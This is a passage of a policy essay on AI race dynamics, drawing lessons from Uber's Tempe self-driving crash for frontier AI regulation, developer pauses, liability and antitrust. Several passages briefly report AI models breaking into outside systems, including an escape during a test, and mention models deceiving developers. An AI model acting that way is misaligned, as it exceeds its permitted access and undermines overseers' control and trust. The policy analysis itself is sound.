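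People can also be wrong about whether a rival is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Companies can make the same mistake, and they know even less about each other's unreleased models.

So the argument is reasonable when a less careful rival is close behind and would continue regardless. It is a poor reason to drop a safeguard that takes little time, or to match a competitor whose models are much weaker. OpenAI's clause at least requires it to tell the public when it acts on the argument, and Anthropic's requires it to publish its comparison with rivals. When Uber's ATG adopted Waymo's practice of using one operator per car, it didn't have to show anyone that the comparison with Waymo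 was valid.

### Leaders that others copy

Leaders can also raise standards at other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", and recruitment is one way it works. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but he is describing his own company's influence and names no examples.

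Safety frameworks are better evidence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published theirs soon after Anthropic's. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI wrote that its approach drew on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies, though it credited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with introducing the idea. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Because of these laws, a developer that copied the practice only for appearances may now have to follow it.

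In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving some outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but the White House had also called for similar steps, and models from both companies had recently broken into outside systems.

Amodei's call that September to slow the development of more capable models also won support within hours from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Trent suspects that Anthropic wanted to protect its position. Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with his staff, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies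 had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter described by the programmer Simon Willison. The chief executives may have been responding more to their own staff than to Amodei.

Developers can copy weaker standards as easily as stronger ones. Anthropic's footnote about rivals appeared in October 2024, Google DeepMind's clause in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. The companies may have reached the same conclusion separately, but the dates suggest copying about as strongly as those of the original frameworks do.

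Amodei admits that a company sets an example best when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers the standards it sets woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. If so, wanting to influence others is a weak reason to think a company needs to lead.

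### Has any leader spent its lead on safety?

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader's safety rises with its lead, so a developer far in front should be careful. Google's behavior before ChatGPT fits this reasonably well, since it kept its chatbots private for more than two years, although it had commercial reasons to do so.

OpenAI after GPT-4 fits this pattern less well. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing the model in March 2023. It also asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI released the model without that delay. For about a year afterwards, no rival's public model clearly matched GPT-4, which was probably the largest lead any developer has had since ChatGPT.

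OpenAI did promise to use part of that advantage for safety. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the same month as the hurried launch of GPT-4o. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had more to do and was committed to doing it.

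The pauses of summer 2026 were more substantial. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, and Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin, and that overhead is ongoing. But both companies were reacting to models that had already misbehaved, much as Uber stopped its tests after the Tempe crash.

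Anthropic's delay in training its next model comes closest to a leader choosing to give up some of its lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

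After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable models. These measures are a real burden for a company that had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before announcing them. However, outsiders cannot tell how far ahead Anthropic is, or whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train.

Anthropic's policy makes a firmer promise if its lead is larger. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The first condition may be close to being met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI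 research, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

The second condition is much harder to meet, because Anthropic would need to know what its competitors are building in private. The promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its American rivals are only a few months behind, so it may never have the evidence that would oblige it to slow down.

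## Rules and institutions that could reduce the pressure

Anthropic wrote the conditions of its own promise to slow down, and it can rewrite them. Laws, courts and outside investigators can hold a company to standards it does not control. They can act on four links between a lag and an accident:

- The reward for speed. If every developer has to complete the same tests before a launch, skipping them no longer gets anyone to market sooner.
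- The freedom to drop safeguards. A permit can require two operators in each test car, for example.
- The chance of being caught. Crash reports, inspections and protected whistleblowers expose shortcuts that would otherwise stay inside the company.
- The cost of harm. Fines and liability make a developer pay for more of the damage it causes.

### What followed the Tempe crash

The NTSB's 2019 recommendations aimed mainly to limit developers' freedom to drop safeguards. It asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require a safety self-assessment from every developer testing on public roads and to judge whether each plan had adequate safeguards. NHTSA already invited such reports, but only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. Some of the reports "read like marketing brochures", an NTSB investigator said in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount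 Up* (2019). The NTSB also asked Arizona to require developers to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each one. Under that rule, ATG would have had to explain how it would keep a lone operator watching the road.

NHTSA (2020) declined to require such reports, replying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate them and that a requirement would not be appropriate "at this time". It asked the NTSB to classify this response as acceptable. The NTSB classifies it as unacceptable and is still waiting for Arizona's response after more than six years, according to its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026. By law, the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB in writing but need not adopt its recommendations, and it often refuses because of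 cost, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

Reviewers can ask useful questions even without agreed measures, though NHTSA had a point about the lack of them. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary application process in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash. All six companies that applied had to supply more information before the state approved them.

NHTSA did more to raise the chance of being caught. In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, some within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It has since relaxed the deadlines in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which allows five days for the most serious crashes, including any in which someone dies, someone goes to hospital or a vehicle hits a pedestrian. Companies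 report lesser damage monthly. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The order covers prototypes, so ATG would have had to report the Tempe crash and probably many of the earlier ones. It does not require reports of near misses, such as those in Robbie Miller's email.

### Where the vehicle rules stand in 2026

Federal rules still don't require companies to manage risk while testing self-driving vehicles on public roads. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a voluntary safety programme proposed under the previous administration. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that industry comments suggested few companies would have joined the programme, while safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, such as the requirement for a brake pedal.

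The agency does plan some new standards. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that it would identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving vehicles, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends. These standards could set a common minimum for finished vehicles, but they would not necessarily protect people from unfinished ones like the car in the Tempe crash.

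Congress may set national rules first. In February, a House panel voted 12 to 11 to approve the SELF DRIVE Act, which would create federal safety standards and override state laws on self-driving vehicles (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A safety advocate quoted in Smart Cities Dive objected that the draft did not require developers to submit their safety cases routinely. Without that requirement, a national law could leave regulators with less information than California's regulators have now.

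Arizona put much of its governor's 2018 order into law in 2021. The Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles*, a summary of the bill, says a licensed driver may use an automated system on public roads if the driver can take back control. A company that wants to run cars without a driver must submit a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that its vehicles meet certain conditions. Neither provision requires experts to review a safety plan. As far as the summary shows, a developer could still test there much as ATG did in March 2018.

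California has required permits to test autonomous vehicles since 2014. To test with an operator on board, a developer must train its operators, test in controlled conditions first and report crashes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can ask for more evidence before it approves an application. New rules, finalised in April 2026, also require a structured safety case. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that developers must complete at least 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles, and 500,000 for heavy ones.

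The 50,000-mile rule would hardly have slowed ATG, whose fleet was probably driving that far every week by early 2018. It could even encourage a company in a hurry to put more cars on the road, as ATG did. The safety case is more promising because it makes a developer explain why its safeguards are enough.

### Did the rules change what developers did?

When the NTSB published its report in 2019, nobody had comprehensively studied whether state testing rules improve safety. Individual episodes suggest that rules work when a regulator can stop a company from operating, but that the company can sometimes move its testing elsewhere. When California stopped Uber's unpermitted trial, Uber sent some of the cars to Arizona. California's rule protected people in San Francisco but may have increased the risk to people in Tempe.

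After the crash, ATG resumed testing under a Pennsylvania permit. The state asked for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, only above 25 mph. ATG used two people at lower speeds, so the crash probably influenced that decision more than the permit did.

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, after reviewing its reports and footage of crashes in Texas. Waymo, the leader, is also under pressure. It recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some of them drove through construction zones at speed. These measures may prevent another accident, but they came only after the first failures.

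Small fines probably matter least. California now lets police cite driverless cars for traffic violations, but the engineer Philip Koopman says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a few hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks the public record of violations might matter more.

Uneven enforcement can even penalise careful companies. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from rules that its cars, which have no manual controls, could not meet. It waited about ten months for approval. According to Bode, Tesla put its Cybercab on the road without going through that process. If NHTSA's investigation finds that Tesla needed an exemption and the penalty is small, other trailing companies will learn that they can avoid a ten-month wait by risking only a small penalty.

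### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act turn some of the developers' voluntary practices into legal duties. The table covers their provisions on the most capable general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
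| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, though regulators can add smaller models |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year for the fullest duties | $500 million a year | None |
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks, with a framework under the code of practice |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code |
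| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on serious risks, and large developers need an anonymous channel | No section of its own, so general state law applies | General EU protections cover breaches of the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which would have made a secret decision to shorten safety tests riskier. But each developer decides what its framework says. The framework can allow weaker safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, and the developer can later lower its standards if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

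SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. The definition covers some thefts and losses of control that injure people, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases where a model deceives its own developer outside a test. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, nobody was injured and the escape began during a test, so the law might not have required a report. As with NHTSA's order, regulators may not hear about the near misses they could learn the most from.

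SB 53 covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. This matters more now that the leading companies hold back their strongest models, because outside scrutiny only at release is no longer enough.

### Do the thresholds exempt late entrants?

Some late entrants fall below the thresholds, including DeepSeek, the one that did most to alarm OpenAI. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of parameters it uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, used 37 billion parameters for each fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 comes out at about 3 × 10²⁴. Both are less than a third of the EU's threshold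 and about a thirtieth of California's, though their successors may be larger.

Distillation widens this gap. SB 53 counts the developer's own training and fine-tuning, but not the training of a rival's model whose answers the developer copied. A company can therefore get closer to the frontier without getting much closer to the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

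Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 but had no product. If it trained a model above California's computing threshold, it would have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model on release, but its lack of revenue would exempt it from needing a safety framework. Anthropic, which published the first such framework in 2023, would also have been exempt that year.

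xAI and Meta get no such exemption. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and both train very large models. So the trailing developer with the worst record among large American companies has much the same duties as the leaders. The EU's law binds them as well, although Meta refused to sign its code of practice and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A simple extension of Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows when an exemption would matter. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the law sets a minimum of 0.7 for everyone, the leader can choose a level just below 0.9 without the laggard overtaking it by cutting safety, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10 per cent.

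If the minimum binds only the leader, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster is about 50 per cent. In this example, the exemption is harmless only if the laggard is at least 0.5 behind, because the leader would then choose full safety anyway. At 0.4 behind, an exempt laggard would not win, but it would limit the leader to a safety level of 0.8. If the minimum applied to the laggard too, the leader could choose full safety. An exemption for companies far from the frontier is therefore reasonable, but it should end well before they become serious competitors. Their models' measured capabilities would be a better test of this than revenue.

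### Federal bills and the Paris Call

No comprehensive federal law governs frontier AI in the United States. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
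- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The power to limit growth in capabilities would most directly reduce the reward for speed, since a developer gains little by rushing towards a level that nobody may exceed. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going further by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development.

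International commitments are weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

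The shared warnings could help a late entrant avoid repeating a leader's failure. But the pledge leaves out the two countries where most frontier developers work, so a careful company cannot rely on it to make its rivals slow down too.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets a company decide which precautions are worth taking, which is useful when regulators know less than its engineers. But it works badly for a small company that could do enormous damage. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the start-up only $5 million in expected liability, because bankruptcy limits what the company can pay. A company worth $500 billion would save the full $500 million, so it would have good reason to install the safeguard.

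Late entrants are often in the start-up's position, so liability may be the weakest deterrent for the companies with the least to lose. Compulsory insurance can partly correct this. If the start-up had to carry $20 billion of cover, halving the risk would cut the insurer's expected payout by $100 million. An insurer that could verify the safeguard could lower the premium by more than the safeguard's cost.

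Insurers first have to estimate the risk, and they have few past AI accidents to base an estimate on. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. California requires $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee to test self-driving cars. That may cover an ordinary crash, but it would cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe.

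Courts also have difficulty assigning responsibility. After the Tempe crash, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez, the safety driver, was charged with negligent homicide. A rule that punishes mainly the last person who could have prevented an accident gives managers little reason to keep a second safeguard. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would put more of the cost on the company that made the design decisions.

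### Investigating AI accidents

An independent investigator can find out what a company would rather not publish. Without the NTSB, outsiders might never have learned that ATG's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history each time it reclassified her. With that finding, other developers could check their own software for the same fault.

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the break-ins by their models, and the public relies mainly on their accounts. An AI investigation board would need the power to preserve model weights, logs and internal messages, since a company can alter or delete these more easily than it can tamper with a wrecked car. The board would also need its own engineers, because the NTSB had to rely on ATG to explain some of ATG's decisions, and few people outside the leading AI companies understand those companies' unreleased models.

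Investigation and liability can conflict, because staff who fear a lawsuit may tell investigators less. American law therefore bars the use of NTSB reports in civil claims for damages, although claimants can collect their own evidence. An AI board could work the same way. Companies should also have to answer its recommendations by a fixed date and publish their reasons for refusing any. Otherwise, the recommendations could remain open for years, as the NTSB's recommendations to Arizona have.

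### Agreements among developers

Developers could agree to test longer or to delay a dangerous model. This would directly address the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe, but competition law makes it risky. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint delay would make customers wait longer for better products.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected the danger of competition itself as a defence. Defending a pact to slow AI development on the grounds that racing is unsafe would be very similar, and could fail for the same reason.

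Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting that they had done so. AI developers could likewise agree to delay safeguards, or use a safety agreement to keep out a cheaper rival.

Some forms of cooperation are much safer legally, such as sharing technical information about failures, paying for common tests and lobbying together for a law. Hua and Belfield (2021) argue in *AI & Antitrust* that developers can further reduce the conflict with antitrust law by designing agreements carefully. A government can largely avoid the problem by imposing the same delay on everyone, including late entrants that would have stayed out of a voluntary pact.

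### Would the rules entrench the leaders?

The main objection to these proposals is that the fixed costs of rules weigh more heavily on newcomers. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $50 million, but 0.1 per cent if the company's revenue is $5 billion. The leaders may therefore welcome rules that slow their challengers. Fewer challengers might make the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but customers would face higher prices and less choice, and a newcomer with better safety methods might never get started.

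Privacy law provides some evidence for this. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent shortly after the EU's data protection law took effect. They tended to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent.

The objection is weaker for frontier AI, because entry is already expensive. If a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. The $5 million compliance programme would add less than 4 per cent. Newer chips make the run cheaper, so compliance would add a larger percentage, but a company with the money to train at this scale can probably afford to write a safety framework.

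Delay is a more serious burden than paperwork. A ten-month wait like Zoox's is longer than most AI developers' leads over their rivals, and could cost a developer more than its compliance budget. Regulators can reduce this cost by setting deadlines for their own decisions. They can also run the expensive tests themselves, so that a newcomer does not need its own laboratory to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Exempting newcomers from the tests would also save them money, but in a close race it would give them an advantage for being less safe.
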